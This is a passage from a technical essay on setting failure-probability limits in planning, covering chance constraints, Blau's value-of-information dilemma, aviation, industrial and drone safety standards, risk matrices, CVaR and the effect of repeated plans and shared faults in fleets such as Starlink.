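The reading is approximate where the plan changes abruptly, as it does between targets D and E on Mars. Any limit within that jump gives a λ of about 800 m, so the 801 m for the 0.1% limit is not specific to that limit. In problems where one accident makes several steps unsafe, the planner applies the penalty λ several times, so the total implied penalty for the accident is a multiple of λ.

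A planner can instead include the cost of failure directly, as a penalty, with no limit on the probability of failure. But a penalty doesn't show in advance how much risk it will allow, and Ono and colleagues object that it is also arbitrary, whereas stakeholders, especially in space missions, usually want an explicit limit. Both points are fair where nobody can agree on L. Choosing Δ still involves an unstated judgment about L, however, and computing λ afterwards makes that judgment explicit.

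### The dispute over fixed limits

Decision theorists have objected since the 1970s that chance constraints have a more basic problem: they conflict with expected-utility reasoning, which gives each outcome a fixed value and chooses the plan with the best average. Under a chance constraint, only the planner's stated objective counts while the risk is at or below Δ, and no benefit can justify a plan whose risk is above Δ. No fixed pair of values for success and failure produces that behaviour for every plan. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Risk Modeling*, a textbook chapter on planning under risk, call the use of chance constraints "limited and controversial". The only support they find for it in decision theory is Herbert Simon's principle of satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough without looking for the best.

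They also object that the method doesn't address what happens when the constraint fails. In one of their examples, a production plan draws on a resource with an average supply of 140 units and a standard deviation of 9.63. To be 95% sure of not running out, the planner may count on only about 124 units. The model treats a shortage of one unit the same as a shortage of thirty, and the plan includes no response to either.

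For this reason Hogan, Morris and Thompson, in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), preferred models with recourse, in which the planner makes some decisions now and others after seeing the outcome, and the total cost includes the cost of correcting any shortage. They called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper, who had proposed the method, replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that their critics had condemned the whole method based on one artificial example and had analysed that example wrongly.

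### When a free test makes things worse

An expected-utility maximiser never loses by looking at a free test result, because it can always ignore the result. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which a chance-constrained planner does lose by looking, and loses more from perfect information than from a sample.

For example, suppose G = 100, L = 1,000, the failure limit is 5%, and cancelling is worth 0. The plan has a 4% risk of failure, so the limit allows it, and its expected value is 56. A free test then becomes available that will show the risk to be either 1% or 7%, with equal probability.

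| Test result | Value of executing | Decision under the 5% limit | Value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is 1% | 99 − 10 = 89 | Execute | 89 |
| Risk is 7% | 93 − 70 = 23 | Cancel | 0 |
| Average | 56 | | 44.5 |

The test lowers the expected value by 11.5 because the limit forbids the plan in the 7% case, where executing it would be worth 23 and cancelling is worth nothing. This safety rule therefore gives the operator an alarming incentive to refuse the test.

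Blau's ordering, in which perfect information is worst, can arise when the objective leaves out the harm and relies on the limit to control it. For example, suppose an aircraft uses 10 units of fuel on a direct route and 20 on a detour. The direct route has a 4% chance of a storm, and the limit is 5%. With no forecast, the aircraft always flies direct and uses 10 units. A perfect forecast forces it to detour on the 4% of days with a storm, so it uses 10.4 on average. A crude forecast that flags only 1% of days, each with an 80% chance of a storm, makes it detour only on those days, for an average of 10.1. Better forecasts look worse because the objective includes the extra fuel but not the benefit of avoiding storms.

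Two exchanges followed Blau's article in the same journal. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), Charnes and Cooper complained that he had only sketched the link between his example and his wider philosophical objections. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, gave a chance-constrained problem an underlying utility function, which removed the anomaly in the value of information. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, answered that the utility problem was no longer equivalent to the chance-constrained one, so it could not refute Blau. Jagannathan, in *Response* (1987), offered a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*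 (1987), used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

In the 1% and 7% case, the free test does harm because the 5% limit doesn't match the stakes. A failure costs 1,000 in the example, but 5% would be the break-even limit if a failure cost 1,900. At that cost, the plan would be worth 20 without the test, 80 after a 1% result and −40 after a 7% result. Cancelling after a 7% result would then be right, and the test would raise the expected value from 20 to 40. If instead the cost is 1,000 and the operator sets the limit at the break-even value of 9.1%, the plan goes ahead after either result and the test does no harm. A company that applies the same 5% limit to every plan will have this mismatch in nearly all of them.

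### Limiting the whole policy

Another reply keeps the 5% limit but applies it to the whole policy of testing and then deciding. If the system executes the plan after either result, the overall risk is the average of 1% and 7%, which is 4%. This policy is within the limit and worth 56, and testing does not lower the value. However, the system will sometimes execute the plan even though the test has shown a 7% risk.

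A limit on the expected damage of a whole policy can lead to behaviour that looks perverse. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover in a cave, with a limit of 5 units of expected damage. Tunnel A is more rewarding than the rock-free tunnel B but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected damage in tunnel A is 8 after a warning of rocks and 2 after an all-clear. The best policy within the limit is to enter tunnel A even after a warning, because the two cases average exactly 5. So in half of all runs the rover enters tunnel A when the expected damage is well over the limit, even though tunnel B is safe. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

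Replanning doesn't fix this. In a simplified version of the cave problem, a rover that replans after the warning, with the limit of 5 still in force, switches to the other tunnel but does worse on average than if it had chosen that tunnel at the start.

A whole-policy limit can also be too strict in hindsight. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Haviv in which a system has an even chance of landing in a situation where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it can choose between an option that earns $20 per step with 10% of its time in bad states and a safer one that earns $10. The limit on expected time in bad states is 12.5%. With the $20 option, the average across both branches is 15%, so the policy cannot use it. Yet a system that has reached the choice has already avoided the bad branch, and 10% is within the limit.

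Chong and colleagues answer that the limit has changed by the point of choice. The possibility of the bad branch has used up 7.5 percentage points, which leaves 5%, and the original policy is still the best one under this smaller limit. They concede that this may not satisfy everyone. Under a principle called time consistency, a decision shouldn't depend on scenarios that the system already knows cannot happen, and the bad branch is now one of them.

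Ho and colleagues propose applying the limit again after every possible observation, counting the damage so far plus the damage still expected. The rover then stays out of tunnel A after a warning. In the earlier example, though, the same rule forbids the 7% case and brings back the loss of 11.5. An operator with a fixed Δ must accept one of these two problems. OSIRIS-REx in effect used both kinds of limit, one for the site as a whole and a looser one for each descent.

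### Thresholds taken from convention

Many engineers avoid these calculations by using a number others have used. A common one is 3σ, meaning the design must tolerate errors of up to three standard deviations. NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, for example, had to land within 10 km of its target with 3σ probability. Lafleur, in *Trading Robustness Requirements in Mars Entry Trajectory Design*, looked for a rigorous justification of 3σ and found none.

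He suggests two possible origins. One is a rule of thumb in statistics that at most 5% of results lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Mathematicians later proved it for every distribution with a single peak, but the 5% was a convention, common in biology and medicine. He thinks factory quality control is the more likely origin. In 1931 Walter Shewhart proposed investigating a manufacturing process when a measurement fell outside 3σ limits, because experience suggested that this balanced the cost of investigating against the value of finding a fault, a balance that has little to do with where a spacecraft should land.

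The label doesn't even fix a probability. The last column below applies the break-even formula, with a fallback worth nothing.

| Meaning of 3σ | Threshold | Implied cost of failure ÷ value of success |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided limit, bell-shaped errors | 99.87% | about 770 |
| Ellipse on the ground, bell-shaped errors | 98.89% | about 89 |
| Worst case for any single-peaked distribution | 95.06% | about 19 |

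Two teams could both promise 3σ and differ by a factor of 40 in how bad they take a failure to be.

Lafleur instead traded the probability against performance. He used simulations of a 2.2-tonne lander entering the Martian atmosphere at 11 angles, with 1,001 runs for each. A steeper entry makes the landing area smaller, but the parachute opens at a lower altitude, which leaves less time for the landing and rules out landing sites on high ground. He required the parachute to open within an ellipse 30 km long, which would suit a rover able to drive 15 km, and varied the probability of meeting that requirement.

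At 3σ, or 98.89%, the parachute opened at a median altitude of 5.8 km. Relaxing the requirement to 2.5σ, or 95.61%, raised that by 930 m. Near 3σ, each extra percentage point of risk added about 640 m. This trade-off rate is the same kind of quantity as λ, and a design team can ask whether it would accept one more miss in every hundred landings for 640 m of altitude. Lafleur thought 3σ reasonable in this case and saw no compelling reason to change it. With a 4σ requirement or a 20 km ellipse, however, small relaxations could bring large gains, because the altitude penalty climbs steeply as the required probability approaches 100%.

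He also doubted that any designer would go far in the other direction, because entry is only one of several events that must all succeed. If five events each have an 80% chance of success, the mission has a 33% chance. He thought 90% would probably be unacceptable too and suggested a realistic minimum of about 95%, which could vary with what the extra risk would gain.

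## How much stricter should the limit be when the harm is worse?

The break-even formula gives a first answer. When failure costs far more than success is worth, the failure limit G / (G + L) is close to G / L, so a loss ten times as bad calls for a limit about a tenth as high. An operator who follows this rule holds the expected harm constant:

Δ × L = K

K is the expected harm the operator accepts per plan. If K is $100, the operator can run a 1% risk of losing $10,000, a 0.1% risk of losing $100,000 or a 0.01% risk of losing $1,000,000. If a plan can fail in all three ways and reaches all three limits, its expected harm is $300. To keep the total at $100, the operator has to divide K among the kinds of failure, much as a planner divides Δ among steps.

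A widely used method for approving drone flights, described below, follows this rule in its targets for mid-air collisions. It allows one collision per 10 million flight hours where the other traffic is mostly small private aircraft, and one per billion where airliners fly. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a paper on keeping drones inside their approved area, assumes that a collision kills everyone on board, 5 people in a small aircraft and 500 in an airliner. Both targets then allow 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per drone flight hour, because the limit is 100 times lower for airliners, which carry 100 times as many people.

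### Extra caution about large accidents

Some regulators go further and tighten the limit faster than the harm grows. Their usual tool is the frequency-number curve, or F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic. The regulator draws a straight line that the curve must stay below:

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

C sets the height of the line and −a is its slope. With a = 1, the frequency limit falls to a tenth when the number of deaths is ten times higher, which is the constant-harm rule. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive called an accident with 50 or more deaths intolerable if its frequency was above one in 5,000 per year, and analysts usually extend that point into a line with a slope of −1. The Dutch guideline for sites that handle hazardous substances has a slope of −2, so it allows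 accidents with 10 or more deaths at a frequency of up to 10⁻⁵ per year, but those with 100 or more at only up to 10⁻⁷.

Read as a statement of priorities, the Dutch slope makes preventing one accident that kills 100 people as important as preventing 100 accidents that kill 10 each, even though the smaller accidents would kill 1,000 people in total. The main objection to extra aversion to large accidents is that a regulator that follows this slope with a fixed safety budget will sometimes save fewer lives than it could.

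Supporters answer that a count of deaths leaves out much of the harm. A large accident can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town or shut down an industry whose services people rely on. Probability estimates are also less reliable for very rare events, which is a reason to leave a wider margin. The first argument is sound, but an operator can account for these further losses by adding them to L and keeping the tenfold rule. The second concerns errors in the estimated probability, which don't always grow with the number of deaths.

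Whatever their slope, the lines can also reject a site with a lower expected toll than one they accept. Suppose the limit is 10⁻³/N per year. One site has a single possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year. It fails because it is just above the line at N = 100, although its expected toll is only 0.0011 deaths per year. A second site, whose possible accidents would kill 1, 10 or 100 people, is exactly on the line at each of those values. It passes with an expected toll of 0.0028 deaths per year. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that such lines can lead to unreasonable decisions and recommends expected utility instead.

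### One in a billion

Civil aviation has the best-known scale of limits. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as AC 25.1309-1B, is the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how makers of large aircraft can show that their systems are safe enough. The guidance is voluntary, but the regulation behind it is binding. It sorts failure conditions by severity and gives each class a limit on its average probability per flight hour:

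- A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work. Its limit is about 10⁻³.
- A major condition significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people. Its limit is about 10⁻⁵.
- A hazardous condition greatly reduces safety margins, or seriously injures or kills a small number of people other than the flight crew. Its limit is about 10⁻⁷.
- A catastrophic condition kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its limit is about 10⁻⁹.

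Failure conditions with no effect on safety have no limit. For the rest, each step up in severity cuts the limit a hundredfold. Whether that is stricter than keeping expected harm constant depends on how many people are at risk. If a hazardous failure kills one person and a catastrophic one kills 200, the limits allow 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷ expected deaths per flight hour, which differ only by a factor of two. If the catastrophic failure kills only two people, its limit allows 2 × 10⁻⁹ expected deaths per flight hour, one-fiftieth of what is allowed for the hazardous failure.

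The figure of one in a billion dates back to Concorde. The FAA sets out the reasoning of British regulators:

1. In the 1960s, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of those accidents, so they wanted all such causes together to stay below one per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷.
3. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions.
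4. They divided 10⁻⁷ equally among the 100, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁹.

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because it still considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. The last step allocates risk equally among an assumed 100 conditions, so an aircraft with 300 such conditions, all at their limits, would have three times the intended total risk.

Besides limiting the probability of a catastrophe, the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause one, however unlikely that failure is, with narrow exceptions, so designers need backups. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests that the condition can really occur. But a result up to three times the limit can still pass, because the FAA treats the limit as an order of magnitude. The FAA also says that these values are not its goals for the accident rate.

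These limits apply to failures of aircraft systems, such as flight controls, engines and their electronics. A plan can also fail while every system works, for instance if the planner chooses a route through a storm or misjudges the height of a ridge. An operator who wants to apply the limits to a plan first has to count these failures too.

The limit also has to cover the whole plan. The 10⁻⁹ per hour figure applies to a single failure condition. The comparable total is 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic system failures, or 10⁻⁶ for severe accidents from every cause. A company that demands 10⁻⁹ for an entire hour-long flight plan is therefore setting a limit 100 times stricter than the one British regulators set for all of Concorde's systems together. For longer or shorter plans, the operator needs to convert the hourly figure to the plan's duration.

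The FAA's probability is also an average over many flights, whereas a planner has to judge one flight in today's weather. The average can be low even if a few flights are very dangerous. Finally, the circular covers people on board and, where relevant, ground crew working next to the aircraft. A delivery drone has nobody on board, so the severity classes would have to cover the people underneath it.

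### Factories, cars and drones

Engineers in other industries also set stricter limits when the harm is worse, but their limits apply to different quantities. IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety functions, such as stopping a machine when someone enters its cage. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each higher level cuts the safety function's permitted failure probability tenfold.

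Suppose a dangerous situation arises once every 10 years, and the operator will accept a fatal accident at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The safety function may then fail in at most one of every 2,000 such situations, which requires SIL 3. If the accident would be ten times as bad and the operator accepts a tenth of the rate, the requirement rises to SIL 4. The levels therefore fit the constant-harm rule, but the operator has to choose the acceptable accident rate first. The accident rate can't be calculated from SIL 3 alone, because it also depends on how often the safety function is needed.

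ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, ranks hazards by severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). A high controllability rank means that the driver or others can rarely avoid the harm. The sum of the ranks determines the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which is A for a sum of 7, B for 8, C for 9 and D for 10. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. The ranks are roughly logarithmic, so adding them resembles multiplying the underlying quantities.

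An ASIL mainly sets how rigorously the designer must develop and test the part. The standard has numerical targets for random hardware faults at the higher levels but none for software errors. Its top severity rank covers fatal injuries without separating one death from several, so a bus crash that could kill many people gets no stricter level than a crash that could kill one driver. In a driverless car, controllability would usually get the highest rank, meaning hardest to control, because nobody is at the wheel to correct a fault.

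Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reports that moving a borderline case from D to C halves the development effort. He also shows that the standard defines exposure loosely. Rank 2 covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and rank 3 covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more often, so a situation that arises six times a year could fall into either. Designers can also measure exposure by frequency or duration, and the choice may change the level.

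The drone method mentioned earlier is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out version 2.5, which EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) adopts for the European Union. SORA first limits the acceptable harm to less than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours, to match crewed aviation. It then derives from that limit how often the operator may lose control of the drone.

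The drone's size and speed and the number of people below determine a ground risk class from 1 to 10. Measures that reduce the effect of a crash can lower this class, but the method does not cover operations with a final class above 7. The final class and a separate class for the risk to other aircraft together determine one of six specific assurance and integrity levels, or SAILs. The operator must then meet up to 17 safety objectives on matters such as drone design, maintenance and training, and higher levels require more evidence.

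According to *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, the method assumes that at SAIL II the operator loses control less than once in 100 flight hours. A commenter on an EASA draft notes that at SAIL III, one death is expected for about every 1,000 losses of control. The target of one death per million hours therefore allows one loss of control per 1,000 hours. Each higher level cuts the permitted rate tenfold because a crash is about ten times as likely to kill someone as at the level below.

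SORA also requires measures to keep a drone from flying away into neighbouring areas. *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a white paper from the British drone association ARPAS-UK, reports that manufacturers and operators agree the assumed probability of a fly-away is unrealistic and not based on real data. They have an interest in lighter requirements, but if the data are missing, nobody can show that SORA meets its own target in those areas.

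The table compares the loosest and strictest numerical limits in each scheme.

| Scheme | What the number limits | Unit | Loosest | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC 25.1309-1B | One failure condition in an aircraft system | Average probability per flight hour | 10⁻³ (minor) | 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) |
| IEC 61508, safety function needed at most once a year | Failure of the function when needed | Probability per demand | 10⁻¹ (SIL 1) | 10⁻⁴ (SIL 4) |
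| IEC 61508, function in frequent or constant use | Dangerous failure of the function | Failures per hour | 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) |
| ISO 26262 | Random hardware faults that defeat a safety goal | Faults per operating hour | 10⁻⁷ (ASIL B and C) | 10⁻⁸ (ASIL D) |
| SORA 2.5, control | Losing control of the drone | Losses per flight hour | 10⁻¹ (SAIL I) | 10⁻⁶ (SAIL VI) |
| SORA 2.5, ground | Deaths of uninvolved people on the ground | Deaths per flight hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
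| SORA 2.5, air | Mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft | Collisions per flight hour | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

The rows use different units, so their exponents can't be compared without converting them. SIL 4 allows 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, but a dangerous failure may hurt nobody if no one is near the machine.

### Risk matrices

When engineers lack good numbers, they often use a risk matrix. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, contains one of the best-known examples. An analyst picks a row for probability and a column for severity and reads off the risk level.

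| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard classifies a death or a loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic, and a loss between $100,000 and $1 million as marginal. It suggests that "occasional" means a probability between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² over an item's life and "remote" a probability between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. The resulting risk level determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

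Tony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* argued that risk matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an earlier version of the military matrix. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first leak as medium and the second as high, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week. A defender of the matrix could object that 10 pounds of fuel in one place may do more damage than the same amount spread over the week.

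That defence is weaker for some cases in the current matrix. Take a two-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million and a 0.9% chance of losing $900,000. The first is catastrophic and remote, so it is rated serious, though its expected loss is only $20. The second is marginal and occasional, so it gets the lower rating of medium, though its expected loss is $8,100. If the analyst squares the losses, as the Dutch line in effect does with deaths, the second risk is still 36 times worse. The matrix misranks the two risks because its "remote" row spans a factor of 1,000 in probability.

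Cox's harshest claim was that a matrix can do worse than random choice when severe events are rarer than mild ones. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his simplified case, which has two levels of frequency and two of severity. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the boundary is at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15 and a risk of 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. Every medium hazard has a smaller risk than every low one, apart from ties at the boundary. An analyst who always dealt with medium hazards before low ones would therefore choose wrongly every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

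Vatanpour and colleagues tested the claim on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were generally rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81, so the data met Cox's condition. For the real infections, the matrix put the higher risks in the higher category, although its low category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found a clear reversal only when they added invented cases from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that users should keep risk matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. The test was mild because none of the 12 infections reached the two highest categories, and the researchers assigned the severity scores themselves.

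Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, accepts that they have many limitations and warns that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. Better training would not fix the problem in Cox's simplified case, though, because the analyst there already puts every hazard in the right cell. Krisper would replace matrices with simulations based on analysts' estimated ranges for frequency and loss. This keeps the information that a matrix discards, but the analysts still have to justify their ranges.

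A designer who has to use a risk matrix can limit ranking errors by making each row and each column span a factor of ten and having the risk level depend only on the sum of the row and column numbers. A single cell then covers risks that differ by up to a factor of 100. Two hazards whose sums differ by one can still be ranked in the wrong order, but only if their risks differ by less than a factor of ten. Hazards whose sums differ by two or more are always ranked correctly. This matrix follows the constant-harm rule as closely as its coarse categories allow.

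### Including the size of the loss

A single chance constraint ignores the size of the loss, as in the production plan that treated every shortage alike. Under a 5% failure limit, these two plans look equally safe:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no loss | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of losing $1,000 | 5% | 4% |
| Chance of losing $100,000 | 0% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $50 | $1,040 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes | $1,000 | $20,800 |
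| Average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes | $1,000 | $100,000 |

The last two rows show the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 5%, the calculation for Plan B is

(4% × $1,000 + 1% × $100,000) / 5% = $20,800

If α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible cost. A small α gives more weight to disasters but also makes the result depend on the rarest events, which are usually the hardest to estimate.

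Banks long used a simpler measure, value at risk, or VaR. This is the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with probability at most α. A limit on VaR is a chance constraint in another form, so it also ignores how far the cost goes above the limit. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an extreme example. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 units, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion units, with the same probabilities. At α = 30%, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second. CVaR is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second. In 2014, the international committee that sets standards for bank regulation replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

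Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle, but not where the cost of failure varies. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover possible damage. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk. With all costs in money, they propose six axioms for it:

1. If one robot costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its deposit must be at least as large.
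2. A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
3. Multiplying every cost by some factor multiplies the deposit by the same factor.
4. The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
5. If the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
6. Two robots with the same probability distribution of costs need the same deposit.

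Expected cost, worst-case cost and CVaR satisfy all six, but VaR violates the fourth. Suppose two independent robots each have a 4% chance of a $1 million accident. At α = 5%, the VaR of each is zero, but the chance that at least one has an accident is 7.84%, so their joint VaR is $1 million. Two plans can likewise each meet a 5% failure limit but exceed it together.

A common measure in robotics, the average cost plus the variance, violates five of the axioms. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose equally likely costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with another whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44, because the first controller's chance of a lower cost increases its variance. A robot that minimises this measure therefore picks the second.

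Majumdar and Pavone offer the axioms for debate and doubt that the fourth and fifth suit every task. For example, a humanoid robot can't treat keeping its torso upright and keeping its gaze steady as separate tasks, so it is unclear what adding a separate deposit for each would mean. A plan can also fail a CVaR limit over the whole task at the start, yet meet it after every possible first step. Whole-policy limits create a similar conflict. Majumdar and Pavone propose applying the measure step by step, though they admit that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

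Under the third axiom, a loss ten times as large counts exactly ten times as much, so a cap on CVaR gives the constant-harm rule for rare failures, without the Dutch line's extra aversion to large accidents. If a plan has only one way to fail, with probability p no greater than α and loss L, its CVaR is pL/α. An operator who caps CVaR at $2,000 with α = 5% therefore requires pL to be at most $100, which allows a 1% risk of losing $10,000 or a 0.1% risk of losing $100,000. An operator who believes that a large accident is worse than its direct damage has to include that judgment in L before calculating the risk.

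## What happens to the risk when plans are repeated?

A failure limit that suits one plan can be far too loose for a thousand. If each plan succeeds with probability p, and one plan's outcome has no bearing on the next, the chance that n plans all succeed is

P(all n succeed) = pⁿ

With p = 95% and n = 14, the chance that every plan succeeds is about 49%. A system that only just meets a 95% threshold on every plan is therefore more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 plans. The table gives the chance of at least one failure.

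| Chance of failure per plan | 14 plans | 100 plans | 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 13% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.14% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Once a failure is almost certain, the expected number of failures is more informative. Over 1,000 plans, it is 50 at a 5% risk per plan and 10 at a 1% risk.

To keep the chance of any failure over n plans at or below Δ, an operator can solve the formula for the limit on each plan, δ:

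δ = 1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/n) ≈ Δ / n

To keep the probability of at least one failure across 14 independent plans (Δ) to 5%, each plan's failure probability (δ) can be at most 0.366%, so each plan needs a success threshold of 99.63%. The shortcut Δ/n gives a slightly stricter limit of 0.357% per plan. By Boole's inequality, this shortcut also works for plans that are not independent.

### When repetition justifies a stricter limit

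Repetition alone doesn't change the break-even probability, because a system that runs a risk 1,000 times also collects the gains 1,000 times. The earlier plan, which has a 4% risk of failure and is worth 56 on average, is worth an average of 56,000 in total if the system executes it 1,000 times.

A stricter limit makes sense when a failure also affects later plans. Suppose a rover has 14 drives ahead of it, each with a 95% chance of success. If a failure loses only that day's drive, the rover completes 13.3 drives on average. If a failure ends the mission, the average is 9.7. Failing on an early drive then also loses all the later ones, so the first drive needs a stricter limit than the last. The same reasoning applies to a company that could survive one crash but not two. If an operator has promised a regulator or an insurer that the total risk will stay below some figure, the limit per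 plan also has to shrink as the number of plans grows.

### Per plan, per hour and per fleet

Converting a limit from one unit to another requires the exposure. If failures occur at a steady rate of r per hour, a plan lasting t hours fails with probability

δ = 1 − e^(−rt) ≈ rt

For example, suppose a company has 500 delivery drones, each making 20 flights of 15 minutes a day on 300 days a year. The fleet makes 3 million flights and flies 750,000 hours a year. SORA, the drone-approval method, sets a limit of one death on the ground per million flight hours, and the middle column of the table is calculated from that limit. The last column is calculated from a 1% annual limit for the whole fleet. Both calculations assume that a fatal accident kills one person.

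| Chance of a death during | SORA's limit | 1% a year for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One flight | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One flight hour | 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One drone's year | 0.15% | 0.002% |
| The fleet's year | 53% | 1% |

A company that only just meets SORA's limit is therefore more likely than not to kill someone in its first year, while a hobbyist with one drone could meet the same hourly limit for decades without an accident. The hourly rate measures how safe the flying is, but we need the annual fleet figure to measure how much harm the public should expect.

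The conversion also assumes that risk builds up evenly with time. If most accidents happen at take-off or landing, splitting an hour of flying into four short trips could nearly quadruple the risk, and a limit per flight would be more accurate than one per hour.

### Shared faults

The formula pⁿ assumes independence, which a fleet rarely has. Its vehicles run the same software, rely on the same data and travel through the same weather. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day:

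| | Independent faults | One fault that stops every vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |

A limit on the chance of any failure is easier to meet with a shared fault than with independent faults, even though the shared fault stops all 1,000 vehicles about once every three years. An operator who could not cope with that needs a separate limit on how many vehicles fail together. Installing new software on a few vehicles first helps, because a faulty update can then stop only those few.

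Dependence matters most when the operator relies on a backup. If a main system and its backup each fail once in 1,000 uses and their faults are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. If 5% of the main system's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, they fail together about once in 20,000 uses.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, has had several shared faults. SpaceX (2022) reported launching 49 satellites that February into an orbit with a low point of about 210 km. A geomagnetic storm raised drag from the upper atmosphere to about 50% more than on any previous launch. Controllers turned 11 satellites to an angle at which they could survive the storm, but the other 38 fell back into the atmosphere and burned up.

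Storms can also disrupt many avoidance decisions at once. Space Intel Report (2024), a trade publication, reports 100 cases in the six months to November 2024 in which a satellite failed to reduce a collision risk as intended. Of these, 25 occurred during severe geomagnetic storms, when drag changed quickly and warnings came too late. In the same period, collision warnings from Space-Track.org, a US data service, stopped three times for 9 to 24 hours, and a fault in one of SpaceX's own ground services lasted 17 hours. Warnings from other suppliers, including the commercial radar company LeoLabs, helped SpaceX because those suppliers did not depend on the service that had failed.

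### Starlink's trigger for moving

Starlink had more than 10,000 satellites by June 2026. A satellite automatically fires its thrusters to avoid a collision when the estimated probability of hitting another object rises above a preset threshold. The plan is to stay on course, the fallback is to move, and the threshold is the highest acceptable probability of failure for staying on course. Many other operators move a satellite at a collision probability of 1 in 10,000.

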